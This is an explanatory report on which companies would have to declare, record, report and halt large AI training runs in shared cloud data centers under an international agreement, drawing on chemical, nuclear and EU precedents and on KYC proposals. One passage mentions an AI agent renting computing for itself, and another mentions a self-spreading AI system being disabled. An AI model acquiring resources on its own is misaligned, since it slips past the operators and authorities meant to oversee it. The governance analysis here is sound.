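# Operator and tenant obligations in shared cloud data centers under an international AI agreement

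## Who controls what in a shared data center

In a multi-tenant data center, several unrelated customers share the facility's computing capacity. Most developers of the most advanced artificial intelligence (AI) models do not own the chips they use, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners*, a public set of estimates of who owns the world's AI hardware. An international agreement to monitor AI development would therefore apply to data centers where one company owns the building, another runs the machines, and a third decides what they compute.

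Suppose a state has promised its treaty partners to declare every large training run on its territory. A training run is the long computation that produces an AI model, and a declaration is a formal statement to an authority about a facility or activity, which others can then check. If a run starts in a building with several thousand customers, the building's owner knows how much electricity goes in, and the company running the chips knows how many each customer has and for how long. Only the customer knows for certain that it is training a model and how large the model will be. The government starts with none of these facts, so it has to decide by law who must supply them. No agreement of this kind appears to be in force as of December 2026.

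### The companies in the chain

The chain of companies can be long. The technology writer Siegler quotes a report in The Information that describes one at a campus in Abilene, Texas. The developer Crusoe builds the data center, and the asset manager Blue Owl and the fund Primary Digital Infrastructure own part of it. Oracle leases it for 15 years and rents up to 400,000 chips in it to OpenAI.

The owners at Abilene are together the site owner, the party that owns the building, power and cooling but not necessarily the chips inside. Oracle is the operator (or compute provider), the company that controls the AI chips in a facility and sells or assigns their use. OpenAI is the tenant, a customer that runs its own jobs on chips an operator controls. OpenAI has its own customers, around one billion people according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), who don't need to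 deal with the operator whose chips process their requests. Abilene serves one tenant, while the operator of a multi-tenant data center fills Oracle's role for thousands of tenants at once.

Operators often own their chips, but not always. *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, from the newsletter Cape Fear Advisors, describes a special-purpose company that bought Google's chips and leases them to Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models. The company carries about $35 billion of debt, of which the chipmaker Broadcom guarantees $29 billion. Forkast, a news site, puts Anthropic's debt from such chip leases at $71 billion and names the investment firms Apollo and Blackstone as arrangers. A law that placed duties on "the owner of the chips" would apply to such a financing company, which may have no staff in the building and may not see what the chips are doing. Control is a better test than ownership.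 Epoch AI uses a similar test, crediting rented chips to the cloud company that provides them, but it warns that outside investors may legally own a share.

Some tenants resell the computing they rent. According to Epoch AI, Microsoft rents some of its computing from neoclouds (younger companies whose main business is renting out AI chips) and rents it on to its own customers. The neocloud bills Microsoft, and Microsoft's files hold the name of the company running the job, so the neocloud may not know who that company is. Tenants, likewise, may not know which other companies their supplier relies on. UNCITRAL's *Notes on the Main Issues of Cloud Computing Contracts* (2019), guidance from the United Nations' trade law commission, lists the extent of subcontracting and layered services among the facts a customer may want to check before signing.

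The same company can also be an operator at one site and a tenant at another. Google rents chips to Anthropic and, according to Epoch AI, is a customer for SpaceX's capacity. Duties to declare or keep records therefore have to depend on a company's role at each site. A register that listed Google only as an operator would be wrong about the SpaceX site.

### Four ways to rent

What each party controls depends on the type of contract. Two kinds of information matter. Service metadata are the records an operator creates while providing a service, such as bills, chip-hours and power use. Customer content is the code, data, models and outputs that a tenant stores or processes on rented machines.

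| Arrangement | What the customer rents | Who controls the chips | Who chooses the software | What the supplier can see without opening customer content |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colocation | Space, power and cooling | The customer | The customer | Power draw, deliveries, visitors |
| Bare-metal rental | Whole physical servers | The supplier | The customer, down to the operating system | Which servers, for how long, power and network traffic |
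| Infrastructure as a service (IaaS) | Raw computing capacity, usually through the supplier's management software | The supplier | The customer, above that management layer | The same, plus more detailed usage measurements |
| Managed service | A ready-made platform, application or AI model | The supplier | Mostly the supplier | Which software runs, and how much each customer uses it |

Colocation comes closest to an ordinary property lease. The landlord is usually responsible for the physical environment and core infrastructure, and the customer for its own servers and the AI models on them, according to the law firm BCLP's *Structuring the next generation of data centre tenant agreements* (2026). The AI company xAI has a cluster of this type in Atlanta, where about 11,000 Nvidia H100 chips and some older ones fill part of a building shared with other companies, according to a data file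 from Globaia. Leases of whole campuses are far larger. OpenAI has signed a 20-year lease on a site in Ohio that SB Energy, a unit of the Japanese group SoftBank, will own and run, according to Deutscher's *OpenAI leases 10-gigawatt AI data center campus from SoftBank’s SB Energy* (2026). The biggest cloud companies also lease data centers. Microsoft, Meta, Alphabet, Amazon and Oracle report about $1.3 trillion of data center leases that have not yet started, according to Sean's *Leases Not Yet Commenced* (2026).

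Property lawyers call a company that rents a data hall a tenant, but for the purposes of an AI agreement, that company is an operator if it controls the chips it brings in, and its landlord is only a site owner. The landlord can see little of how the chips are used. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), a survey of monitoring methods, treats metered power at a facility as a coarse proxy for computing activity. The landlord can tell from a meter that a hall is busy, but not who is using the chips if the company in the hall rents them onward. The landlord does control the perimeter, which matters for inspectors' access, and BCLP describes contracts that now specify biometric checks, vehicle barriers and round-the-clock surveillance.

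In bare-metal rental, the tenant gets entire machines with little or none of the operator's software on them. The operator can still cut the network or the power, but it has fewer tools for monitoring what happens inside the servers. Deals for whole clusters may be bare-metal rentals. Cape Fear Advisors report that SpaceX's prospectus records an agreement under which Anthropic pays $1.25 billion a month through May 2029 for capacity across two data center clusters, with either side able to cancel on 90 days' notice. Those terms do not specify how much of SpaceX's management software stays on the machines. A national authority would have to find out, because that software determines what the operator can measure.

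Infrastructure as a service (IaaS) is what most people mean by "the cloud". *The NIST Definition of Cloud Computing* (Mell and Grance, 2011), which the US standards institute still publishes, defines it as an arrangement in which the customer can run any software it likes, including its own operating system, but does not manage the underlying infrastructure. The paper also describes two features of cloud computing that matter for declarations. The supplier meters usage, so a record of quantity exists from the start. The supplier also pools its machines and reassigns them with demand, so the customer generally does not know exactly where its job runs, though it may be able to choose a country or a data center. A small tenant could therefore declare its work honestly and still be unable to name the building, while a developer that reserves tens of thousands of chips will usually know more about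 the location.

OpenAI rents computing capacity from Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave, among others, and Anthropic rents mainly from Amazon, Google and Microsoft. Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024) argue in *Governing Through the Cloud* that billing data and basic technical measurements are probably enough for operators to tell large-scale training from inference (running a finished model to answer queries) and to estimate how much computation a customer has used. These data do not show what a model was trained on or whether the developer ran a particular safety test, and the operator would have to read customer content to find out. The paper describes compute providers as securers, record keepers, verifiers and enforcers. It assesses feasibility and does not report a trial against tenants who try to hide their activity.

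Anthropic warns investors in its prospectus that its suppliers may "gain insight" into its business and computing needs, according to Forlini (2026), *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*. Companies list many risks in such documents, so this is weak evidence of what Amazon or Google actually learns, but it does suggest that metadata alone can be commercially sensitive.

With a managed service, the supplier also runs the software. Epoch AI notes that the large clouds all host models from developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic, and that customers reach these models through a programming interface. A bank that sends questions to a hosted model controls only its questions and a few settings. It would be the wrong party to ask about the model's training, which may have happened years earlier in another country.

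Some contracts don't fit neatly into any of these types. Under a program called Anthropic Direct, partners will secure land, power and buildings and manage the data centers, and Anthropic will lease the computing from them for five years at a cost of $125.2 billion, Forlini reports. Whether Anthropic is a tenant or an operator depends on who can assign the chips and lock a user out. *Who Owns What Inside an AI Data Center (And How to Tell)*, from the newsletter Global Data Center Hub (2026), uses Meta's $12 billion purchase of computing from the neocloud Nebius as an example of how power, building, chips and service can each have a different owner, even when a headline names only one.

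### From the treaty to the company

A treaty binds the states that join it, but in most legal systems it places no obligations on a cloud company until the state passes a law. That law would name a national authority, the government body that collects information from companies and makes the state's declarations. It would also specify which companies have which obligations, let officials demand records and enter premises, and set penalties. A company that then hides a training run breaks national law, and the state is answerable to its treaty partners. Inadequate statutes do not excuse the state, because the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties bars states from using internal law to justify failing to perform a treaty.

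Governments already work through private companies in this way. Heim and colleagues give the example of anti-money-laundering rules, which states coordinate internationally and which require banks to verify customers, keep records and act against illicit payments. UNCITRAL reminds cloud customers that contract clauses cannot override mandatory law, so an operator that had promised secrecy would still have to disclose information if a statute required it.

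It would yield, at least in the country that passed the statute. But the data center may be in one state, the operator's headquarters in a second, and the tenant in a third, with no employees ever sent to the site. The host state has direct power over the building and the machines but much less over the foreign tenant. It can influence the tenant mainly through the operator, by forbidding the operator to serve customers who withhold information. This is a strong reason to give operators some duties even where the tenant knows more.

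An agreement on large training runs would need companies to do five things.

- Declare. Someone has to state formally what the facility contains and what large runs take place there. The operator can count the chips; the tenant knows the purpose.
- Keep records. Someone has to preserve the bills, chip-hours and usage logs against which an authority can later test a declaration.
- Report. Someone has to tell the authority about particular events, such as a customer passing a threshold. Heim and colleagues separate this from record keeping: in many cases they would have providers hold information and release it only under existing legal powers, with automatic reports perhaps reserved for large training runs.
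- Admit inspectors. The site owner can open the gate and the operator can open the machine room and its logs. The tenant's code is out of reach without the tenant's help, or a technical means of getting around that.
- Stop a job. A tenant can end one run and leave its other work untouched. An operator can close the tenant's account. A site owner can do little except cut the power, which in a shared hall would also halt the work of strangers.

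### Measuring a training run

The duty to declare a run would depend on its size. The usual unit is the FLOP, one arithmetic operation on numbers with fractional parts, and the total used in training measures the size of the run:

training compute = chips × peak FLOP per second × utilization × seconds

Utilization is the chips' actual speed as a fraction of their theoretical peak speed. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) offer this formula to developers who must work out whether their models cross the EU AI Act's thresholds.

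This hypothetical example applies the formula. A campus holds 100,000 chips. One customer, Tenant T, rents 40,000 of them for 90 days, which is 7,776,000 seconds, and uses them all for a single training run. Each chip has a peak speed of 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, and T achieves 40% of it. Other customers share the remaining 60,000 chips. The treaty in this example requires a declaration for any run above 10²⁶ FLOP.

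40,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.40 × 7,776,000 ≈ 1.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP

At this pace, T crosses the threshold on day 73. The assumptions are in line with figures from the Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's scientific service, which puts the H100's peak close to 10¹⁵ FLOP per second for 16-bit numbers, typical utilization between 20% and 60%, and the length of a leading training run at two to four months. T would need fewer chips if they were newer. Google's TPUv7 performs about 2.3 times as many operations as an H100, according to Epoch AI, so roughly 17,400 TPUv7s would match T's 40,000 H100s. A rule that counted only chips would treat these two fleets very differently.

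The operator's bills show two of the four factors, how many chips T rented and for how long. The operator can look up the third, peak speed, in the manufacturer's data sheet if it knows which number format T uses, since 8-bit arithmetic typically runs twice as fast as 16-bit. It can't get the fourth, utilization, from either source. T's run would total 6.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP at 20% utilization, which needs no declaration, and 1.9 × 10²⁶ at 60%, which does. It would reach the declaration threshold at about 32%. With only its bills, the operator could tell the authority that T may have crossed the threshold but couldn't confirm it. The bills also wouldn't show whether T ran one large job or a dozen small ones.

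T can also check the figure using the model's size and training data. For many language models, training compute is roughly six times the number of parameters (the adjustable values inside the model) times the number of tokens (fragments of text) in the training data. One trillion parameters and 20.7 trillion tokens give the same 1.2 × 10²⁶. The parameter and token counts are T's trade secrets, which is partly why the Joint Research Centre recommends the hardware formula to regulators. The European Commission accepts figures accurate to within 30%. That margin around T's total runs from about 0.9 to 1.6 × 10²⁶, which includes the threshold, so even T's own estimate is open to dispute.

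Totals for the whole site would not distinguish one customer training a giant model from thousands running small jobs. At 40% utilization, the campus performs 10²⁶ operations every 29 days in either case.

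## How treaties and treaty drafts assign duties at shared sites

Several companies often share a chemical or nuclear site too, and existing agreements have rules for who reports what there. Most make the state responsible for reporting and leave it to national law to assign the duty to a company. That duty may fall on the company that controls the site, the company that carries out the activity, or a single operator designated in advance. In a shared data center, these can be different companies.

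### Chemical plants and chemical parks

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, bans chemical weapons and requires declarations about civilian plants that handle certain toxic chemicals and their ingredients. Its duties fall on "each State Party". Article VI obliges states to declare these plants and let inspectors in, and Article VII obliges them to prohibit people and companies on their territory from doing anything the convention forbids states to do. In India, according to a legal text that Indian Kanoon publishes, the government has to collect data continuously from industrial units across the country and needs a National Authority to deal with the OPCW, the organization that sends the inspectors. The agreement that sets inspection terms for a particular facility is between the state and the OPCW, and the company that runs the facility is not a party to it.

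The Chemical Weapons Convention's Verification Annex defines industrial facilities at three levels. A unit is the equipment needed to produce, process or consume a chemical, such as a set of vessels. A plant is a relatively self-contained area or building that contains one or more units, along with the records of declared chemicals moving in and out. A plant site is a local group of plants "under one operational control", including common infrastructure such as utilities, laboratories and waste treatment. The definition does not depend on who owns the land.

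In a chemical park, several companies run their own plants on one estate, and a separate company often supplies the steam, power and waste treatment. As the annex is worded, each company in control has its own plant site within the park, and the state declares each site separately. Under Part VII of the annex, which covers Schedule 2 chemicals (those with some commercial uses that could also help to make weapons), a declaration names the company operating the plant site and, separately, the company operating each plant, so it can record that one company runs a site and another runs a plant on it. The definition of a plant site includes a waste treatment center, but doesn't specify which company's site the center belongs to when an independent company serves the whole park.

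The thresholds in Part VII also apply plant by plant. For many Schedule 2 chemicals, the threshold is one tonne a year. Two companies that each process 600 kilograms a year in separate plants stay below it, even if the plants are next to each other.

US regulations for the Chemical Weapons Convention require the owner, operator or senior management official of a facility to file. This gives the government someone to pursue in almost every case, but the regulations don't rank the three, so a landlord and the company running the plant could each assume that the other had filed. The scope clause of the same regulations comes closer to a rule for rented property. It exempts certain government facilities, but not a facility that an agency owns and leases to a company that is free to decide how to use it.

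Tenant T, the hypothetical customer in the previous section, trains a model on 40,000 of a campus's 100,000 chips. T's chips correspond roughly to a unit, the hall around them to a plant, and the campus to a plant site. The operational-control test could point to either the operator or T. The operator assigns the chips and can lock T out, which would make the campus a single plant site with the operator as declarant. But T decides what the chips compute, much as a chemical company decides what its vessels make, and on that view T's block of chips is a plant of its own. In a chemical park, one company usually has both kinds of control. The annex's definitions don't explain "operational control", so they don't settle which kind counts. The US lease clause would point to T, because T decides what the chips are for.

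In a challenge inspection, which one state requests on another's territory, location matters more than control. The Chemical Weapons Convention defines the inspection's perimeter by coordinates or a description on a map. A perimeter around a chemical park would include every company inside, even those with nothing to declare. An inspection aimed at T could likewise include machines used by unrelated tenants, whose main protection would be managed access (rules that let a site shield sensitive items).

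### Nuclear locations and rented laboratories

The Additional Protocol is an agreement that a state can sign with the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) in addition to its basic inspection agreement. It extends reporting to activities that involve no nuclear material, such as research on uranium enrichment. The state draws the boundary of each nuclear site and has to include nearby installations that provide or use essential services. It also has to describe every building inside the boundary and its use, so a building there that is leased to an unrelated company needs a description too.

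US rules assign companies' reporting duties by activity. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Reporting requirements* section requires a company to report to the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security if it was "engaged in" listed work, which includes certain research, equipment manufacturing and uranium mining. A company that conducts research on the government's behalf files the report itself. The section has no special rule for leased space, so if a company did such research in a rented laboratory, the company would be engaged in it, not the landlord.

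A companion rule in the Code of Federal Regulations (2008) makes "the owner, operator, or senior management official" of a reportable location responsible for submitting the reports. For a rented laboratory, the activity rule applies to the renter, while this one could also cover the landlord as the location's owner. For inspections, the Code of Federal Regulations (2017) gives "the owner, operator, occupant, or agent in charge" as examples of people who may receive notice that IAEA inspectors are coming. "Occupant" is the closest word to "tenant" in these provisions, and it appears in the access rule but in neither reporting rule.

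An activity rule would require T to make the declaration, since T is doing the training. That puts the duty on the party that knows the purpose and size of the run. But the US reports concern particular locations, so a small cloud tenant that didn't know which building its job was running in would have to get the address from the operator.

The reporting deadlines are a bigger problem. A company that starts a listed activity must file its first report by 31 January of the following year. If T started its 90-day run on 1 February, the run would end in early May, almost nine months before the report was due. The Bureau can demand extra information within 15 days, but only when the IAEA asks for clarification of something already reported. These deadlines suit mines and factories because they stay in place long enough to be inspected.

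### One operator liable for everything

The nuclear liability conventions determine who pays after an accident. Under the Vienna Convention on Civil Liability for Nuclear Damage (1963), "no person other than the operator shall be liable", apart from limited exceptions. The Paris Convention (1960) has a similar rule for its members, most of them in western Europe. Lawyers call this channeling. The operator is whichever company the state has designated or recognized as such for that installation. Victims don't have to prove fault or find out whether the designer, a subcontractor or the plant's staff caused a valve to fail. The operator must carry insurance or other financial security. It can recover its costs from a supplier only if a written contract provides for that. It can also recover them from an individual who caused the damage on purpose.

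The Vienna Convention on Civil Liability for Nuclear Damage lets a state treat several nuclear installations at one site as a single installation if they have the same operator. If two operators cause damage and their shares of it can't reasonably be separated, each is liable for all of it.

A strict version of this for AI would make the cloud operator solely responsible if a tenant's run went undeclared. The authority could then pursue a company with assets in the host state, and the operator would have a strong incentive to use the rental contract to demand information from the tenant.

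Nuclear liability is a weaker precedent for data centers than the shared word "operator" makes it seem. A nuclear operator runs the reactor, and the conventions shield the companies that supply its equipment and services. In a data center, T runs the process, and the cloud operator is one of the suppliers. Channeling liability to T instead would also have drawbacks, because T might be a foreign shell company with few assets, while an operator that had ignored obvious signs would pay nothing. Liability also depends on someone bringing a claim. People usually notice a serious nuclear accident, but a successfully hidden training run may harm nobody for years, and no claim would arise.

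Under the looser US Price-Anderson Act, courts can hold parties other than the nuclear plant operator legally responsible, but insurance and an industry fund arranged through the operators cover the claims. An AI agreement could similarly hold the tenant liable for a false declaration and require the operator to guarantee the fine, which would give both companies some incentive to ensure that declarations are accurate.

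### Energy reports from European data centers

Of the precedents in this section, only the European Union's energy rules were written for data centers. *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/1364* (2024) requires yearly reports on data centers whose computing equipment has an installed power demand of at least 500 kilowatts, and it makes data center operators "the reporting entities". On a campus with several data centers, the operator of each one reports separately, much as plant sites in a chemical park have separate declarations.

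Unlike a treaty, an EU regulation binds companies directly, but enforcement still depends on national law. The European Data Centre Association's guide *EU Reporting Scheme for data centres Explained* (2024) notes that member states set the penalties. An operator that failed to report would probably face no penalty in a country that had not yet set one.

The regulation's terms don't match the ones needed for an AI agreement, which separate control of the building from control of the chips.

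| Term in the EU regulation | What that party provides or uses | Closest role in an AI agreement | Must report? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colocation data center operator | Provides space, power, cooling and security | Site owner | Yes |
| Colocation customer | Installs and manages its own servers | Operator, and tenant too if it runs its own jobs | No |
| Co-hosting data center operator | Provides the building services and the servers | Operator | Yes |
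| Co-hosting customer | Runs its own services on the supplier's servers | Tenant | No |

Reporting is difficult in colocation data centers because the reports have to cover the computing capacity of servers and the size of storage equipment, but a colocation landlord neither owns its customers' machines nor has access to them, as the EUDCA points out. DIGITALEUROPE (2024), a technology trade association, questioned whether customers could share even aggregated data with the landlord, and asked that they not have to do so before 2026. The regulation gives colocation operators several concessions, which supports the two associations' objections even though both represent businesses that would bear the cost of reporting.

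For the first two reporting periods, a colocation operator that can't get enough data may estimate the share of its computer-room floor that the report covers. It may also extrapolate the capacity of new servers from those that account for at least 90% of their installed power. The regulation suggests, but doesn't require, an anonymous system for collecting customers' figures. The EUDCA notes that the regulation doesn't require customers to take part, either. The association suggests that national laws could strengthen this system or protect colocation operators from penalties for the missing data. It has made a similar argument about incident reports, which it says landlords can't enforce when the fault is in a client's equipment.

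Early results don't show how much harm this gap did. *Assessment of the energy performance and sustainability* (2025), a study for the Commission by the consultancy EY and the research institute Borderstep, includes a sample table for Germany in which 99 of 203 colocation centers reported, but only 36 of 168 co-hosting centers did. If missing customer data were the main obstacle, colocation centers should have reported at a lower rate, since co-hosting operators run the servers themselves. The table is weak evidence either way, because its counts by type add up to 230 reporting centers while its stated total is 335, and because the reports covered 2023, before operators had to report server capacity.

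In March 2026, European Commission staff drafted an amendment that would let colocation operators use floor-area estimates indefinitely (*Commission Delegated Regulation supplementing Directive (EU) 2023/1791*). The final text, *Commission Delegated Regulation establishing a common Union rating scheme for data centres*, came out on 21 September 2026. The Brussels Times' *EU eyes tighter control on data centre power as demand surges* (2026) reported that the European Parliament and the Council would have two months to scrutinize it.

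On T's campus, the 2024 regulation would require the operator to report the location, power use and computing capacity, but not T's name. If T had installed its own chips in a rented hall, the landlord would have to report, and T could refuse to help. An estimate is good enough for energy statistics, but in an AI declaration, the forbidden run might be taking place in the part of the floor that the landlord couldn't see. A law that required the site owner to make the declaration would also need to require the companies on the site to supply the facts.

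### Where the comparison with chips fails

A chemical plant built for one product usually makes that product for years. Switching to another may require new piping and different raw materials, which an inspector can see. A cluster of chips can switch from answering chatbot questions to training a model within minutes, with no deliveries, building work or visible change to the hall.

Some chemical plants are less predictable because they make different products in turn in the same vessels. The Chemical Weapons Convention requires states to declare whether a Schedule 2 plant is dedicated or multi-purpose. Even at a multi-purpose plant, staff have to clean the vessels between products, and inspectors can take samples or compare stocks with the records. The main traces of computation, by contrast, are logs, power readings and saved copies of the model, all held by the companies under inspection.

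The convention also requires states to declare the Schedule 2 production they expect in the coming year, and to declare any extra activity at least five days before it starts. T could meet that deadline easily, because companies prepare for a 90-day run well in advance. Tenants who declare nothing are the harder problem. A yearly register of the companies in a chemical park stays roughly accurate until the next one, but a register of cloud tenants might be wrong within hours, because an operator can give the same chips to a new customer every day. A register of buildings and chips would go out of date slowly.

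Billing records give cloud operators one advantage over a chemical park's landlord. The landlord may know how much steam a company buys, but can infer little from that about which chemical the company makes. A cloud operator bills for chip-hours, which are much closer to the quantity that an AI agreement would limit.

### The AI drafts

The most detailed draft comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns to halt the development of superintelligent AI. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a coalition led by the United States and China. The coalition would require approval before a training run starts, instead of relying on yearly declarations. Training above 10²⁴ FLOP would be illegal. For runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, the state would have to report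 the run in advance, and on-site inspectors from both leading countries would have to approve it in writing.

These limits are far below the 10²⁶ FLOP in the Tenant T example. T's 40,000 chips perform about 1.6 × 10¹⁹ operations per second at 40% utilization. They would pass the reporting threshold in a little over ten minutes and the legal limit in about 17 hours, so an operator relying on monthly bills would find out far too late. The reporting threshold would also affect many more tenants, since a customer with only 100 of the same chips would reach it in about three days. On a campus with thousands of customers, the question of who reports might arise every day.

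The draft addresses its duties to "each Party", meaning each state that joins. A state must not permit "any entity within its jurisdiction" to exceed the limits, and must report the monitored runs of those entities. The articles on training and chips don't distinguish a company that runs chips from one that rents them. The information they require does fall into two groups, though:

- For the chips, the state must submit a register with their location, type, quantity, serial numbers where available, and network connections, and update it at least every 90 days. A cloud operator would have all of this.
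- For a monitored run, the state must provide all the training code, all the training data and an estimate of the total FLOP. In a rented cluster, the tenant would have these. The operator could at most help with the estimate.

A state would therefore need information from both companies, and could comply only if its law required each of them to hand over its part. Scher and colleagues expect states to implement the agreement through domestic law of this kind. They cite the US law that carried out the Chemical Weapons Convention, and the changes to the Clean Air Act that followed the Montreal Protocol on ozone-depleting substances. They also leave much detail to later annexes, which may be why there is no rule for tenants. An annex could add one without changing the main text.

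Two gaps would be harder to leave to national law because they concern relations between states. One is jurisdiction. The reporting duty depends on which state the "entity" belongs to, so if T is incorporated in one member state and rents chips in another, both states might have to report the run, or each might expect the other to report it. The Chemical Weapons Convention largely avoids this problem for its declarations by tying them to plants, which have a fixed location. An AI agreement could similarly give the first duty to the state where the chips are and require the tenant's home state to help.

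The other gap is that the draft's rule on transfers may not cover a change of tenant. States must give at least 14 days' notice of "any planned transfer of AI chips" and wait for approval, but the clause mentions routing, custody and receipt, which suggests it means physical shipments. On that reading, 40,000 chips could pass from a bank to T overnight without notice, because they never leave their racks. However, if a change of tenant counted as a transfer, cloud companies could no longer rent out chips at short notice. A compromise would require notice only when one tenant gains control of more than a set amount of capacity.

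The draft would also make some kinds of sharing less common. States would aim to keep AI chips apart from unrelated computers, which Scher and colleagues compare to a rule in the 1991 START I treaty that kept intercontinental missiles away from space-launch sites. Inspectors would then have fewer ordinary web servers to rule out. But T could still share a hall of AI chips with hundreds of other customers.

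Other proposals also start with the duties of states. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) sets out a moratorium on dangerous AI development and takes some of its principles from the Chemical Weapons Convention and the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, both of which place their duties on states. *From Compute to Coercion*, the abstract of a legal paper on hostile uses of AI that fall short of armed force, examines how states could meet their duties by regulating cloud providers. It does not claim that providers have a general duty of their own under international law. A provider's duties would depend on how likely and severe the harm is, and on the provider's knowledge of the risk, control over the infrastructure, available means and leverage over the customer.

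On T's campus, these criteria would give substantial duties to the operator, which can suspend T's account, and few to a site owner with only an electricity meter. But the framework concerns infrastructure providers, so it would not require T to hand over the training code and data that Scher and colleagues want inspectors to see before a run begins. The state would need a separate law for that.

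## Duties placed on the operator

The simplest national law for carrying out an AI agreement would place most of the duties on operators. Few companies control enough chips for a very large training run, and those that do already keep billing and usage records and can lock a customer out. They also have buildings and bank accounts that a government can reach, which a foreign tenant may not.

The number of operators covered depends on the number of chips at which the law starts to apply. In 2024, Heim and colleagues listed nine notable hyperscalers (the companies with the largest computing fleets), including Amazon, Google, Microsoft, Alibaba and Tencent, but no neoclouds such as CoreWeave. A law aimed at runs as large as Tenant T's, which uses 40,000 chips, would mainly affect hyperscalers and the larger neoclouds. A law that starts at several hundred chips, as a US export rule of November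 2026 does, affects many more operators, some of which may never have dealt with a regulator of this kind.

According to Egan and Heim's *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (2023), the main advantage of renting chips over selling them is the power to cut a customer off. Once a chip has left the country, the exporting government can't recall it, and a buyer can combine many small purchases into one large cluster. A rented chip stays in the operator's rack, so the operator can end the rental at any time.

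### Four roles for a compute provider

In 2024, Heim and colleagues proposed dividing the operator's possible duties into four roles. The US government had begun to plan such duties by then, but no country had adopted the scheme as a whole.

The operator has a duty to secure the building and the network to prevent the theft of models and their training data. This matters to an agreement because a thief could run a stolen model in a data center that no state has declared.

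The operator keeps selected, high-level records, such as how much computation each customer has used. The records let an authority look for runs that a tenant should have reported. After an accident or an attack, they also connect an account to a real company.

A verifier has to check records, while a record keeper only files them. In T's case, the verifier would compare T's invoices with T's declaration and ask about any difference. It would also confirm who the customer is and, if the law requires a license for a model, whether the model has one.

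An enforcer restricts or ends a customer's access to computing. Heim and colleagues give the examples of refusing to run an unlicensed model and disabling an AI system that spreads from machine to machine like a computer worm.

The same duties would apply to a company that trains models on its own chips, because a developer could otherwise avoid the checks by describing its work as internal use. Google would therefore have to keep records on its own research teams as well as on tenants such as Anthropic. The proposal does not cover services that offer only a finished AI model.

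One problem with the enforcer role is that it makes private companies act as police. Governments have done this many times. Heim and colleagues point out that airlines must verify passengers' identities and refuse boarding in certain cases, that some countries make telecommunications companies retain customer data, and that cloud companies must detect and report child sexual abuse material. These precedents show that the arrangement is legally ordinary, but not that it is fair to customers. Banks have responded to money-laundering rules by closing the accounts of whole groups of lawful customers, because checking each customer cost more than the account earned. A cloud operator could treat small foreign developers the same way.

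Cloud operators also have a conflict of interest that airlines don't. Google and Microsoft develop AI models and rent chips to competing AI developers. An operator allowed to stop any job it considered suspicious could stop a rival's. Even stopping a job by honest mistake would be expensive. At a hypothetical $2 per chip-hour, 40,000 chips cost T $1.92 million a day, and T would also lose time against its competitors.

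The risk is much smaller if the operator doesn't make the decision. The operator could report a suspected breach, preserve the evidence, and then carry out a written order from the national authority, which T could challenge in court. The law might allow a short emergency pause without an order. A pause of a few hours would do limited harm, because T could usually resume from its last saved copy of the model. The operator would still have to monitor its customers, which some people will object to on principle.

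### Know-your-customer checks

All four roles require the operator to know who the tenant is. A know-your-customer (KYC) check verifies a customer's identity, owners and purpose before or during service. Banks developed the practice, and Microsoft had already suggested applying it to AI when Egan and Heim set out their scheme. At that time, US cloud companies were not required to verify a customer's identity before renting out advanced AI chips.

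Under the scheme, checks would begin only when a customer's total computation passed a threshold, so most cloud customers would never notice them. Operators could roughly estimate that total from the customer's bills. The government would revise the threshold regularly, because developers learn to train equally capable models with less computation.

Above the threshold, the operator would collect information about the customer, look for fraud, keep records, and report any customer that matched a "high-risk" profile the government had drawn up. The government could also order it to refuse service. Egan and Heim wanted the Commerce Department to build the expertise to run the scheme with industry. They also recommended guidance on competition law, because operators would need to share information about customers who try to evade the threshold, and sharing customer data with rivals may break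 antitrust rules.

Egan and Heim opposed a blanket ban on Chinese customers and preferred to monitor large users and refuse particular companies. They expected a ban to cost US cloud companies business and push Chinese developers toward other suppliers, where the United States could not monitor their use. The scheme covered only training and left inference for later. In a footnote, they raised the possibility that an AI agent might rent computers for itself, which seemed remote in 2023. Operators could guard against this by confirming that every account belongs to a real person or company.

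The US government took up part of this idea in October 2023, when President Biden's Executive Order 14110 told the Commerce Department to make cloud companies identify foreign customers and report the large models those customers trained. Heim and colleagues welcomed this as a start, but argued that the rules should also cover domestic customers, since an American company can train a dangerous model too. An AI agreement would need that extension, because a state that monitored only foreign customers could not tell its treaty partners how many large training runs were taking place on its territory.

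### The US proposals of 2024

A rule that Commerce proposed in January 2024 would have required US IaaS providers to run a customer identification program for foreign customers, covering whoever ultimately owns or controls an account as well as the named holder. Providers would have had to keep the records for two years after an account closed and certify their programs to Commerce every year. After learning of a foreign customer's transaction that could result in a large AI model with potential for malicious cyber activity, a provider would have had 15 days to report it.

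The executive order temporarily defined such a model as one that needs more than 10²⁶ operations to train and is trained on a connected cluster in one data center with a peak speed of 10²⁰ operations per second. T's run meets the first criterion, at 1.2 × 10²⁶ operations. Whether it meets the second depends on whether "cluster" means the tenant's share or the operator's whole campus. T's 40,000 chips reach only 4 × 10¹⁹ operations per second in 16-bit arithmetic, while the campus's 100,000 chips reach 10²⁰. Chemical declarations similarly depend on where one plant ends and the plant site begins.

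President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, and Commerce does not appear to have finalized the rule. The rule was also based on a January 2021 order, which covered customer identification but not AI training.

California's legislature went further with SB 1047, a bill on AI safety that it passed in August 2024. Its computing-cluster clauses applied to domestic customers as well as foreign ones. When a customer used enough computing to train a model covered by the bill, the operator had to:

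- obtain the customer's identity, contact details, means of payment and business purpose;
- assess whether the customer intended to train a covered model, and repeat the assessment before each further use on that scale;
- record the internet addresses and times of access;
- keep records for seven years and give them to the state's attorney general on request; and
- be able to shut down promptly all the resources that the customer was using to train or operate models.

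A model was covered if training it took more than 10²⁶ operations and more than $100 million of computing. T's run would have qualified. It uses 86.4 million chip-hours, which cost about $173 million at $2 each.

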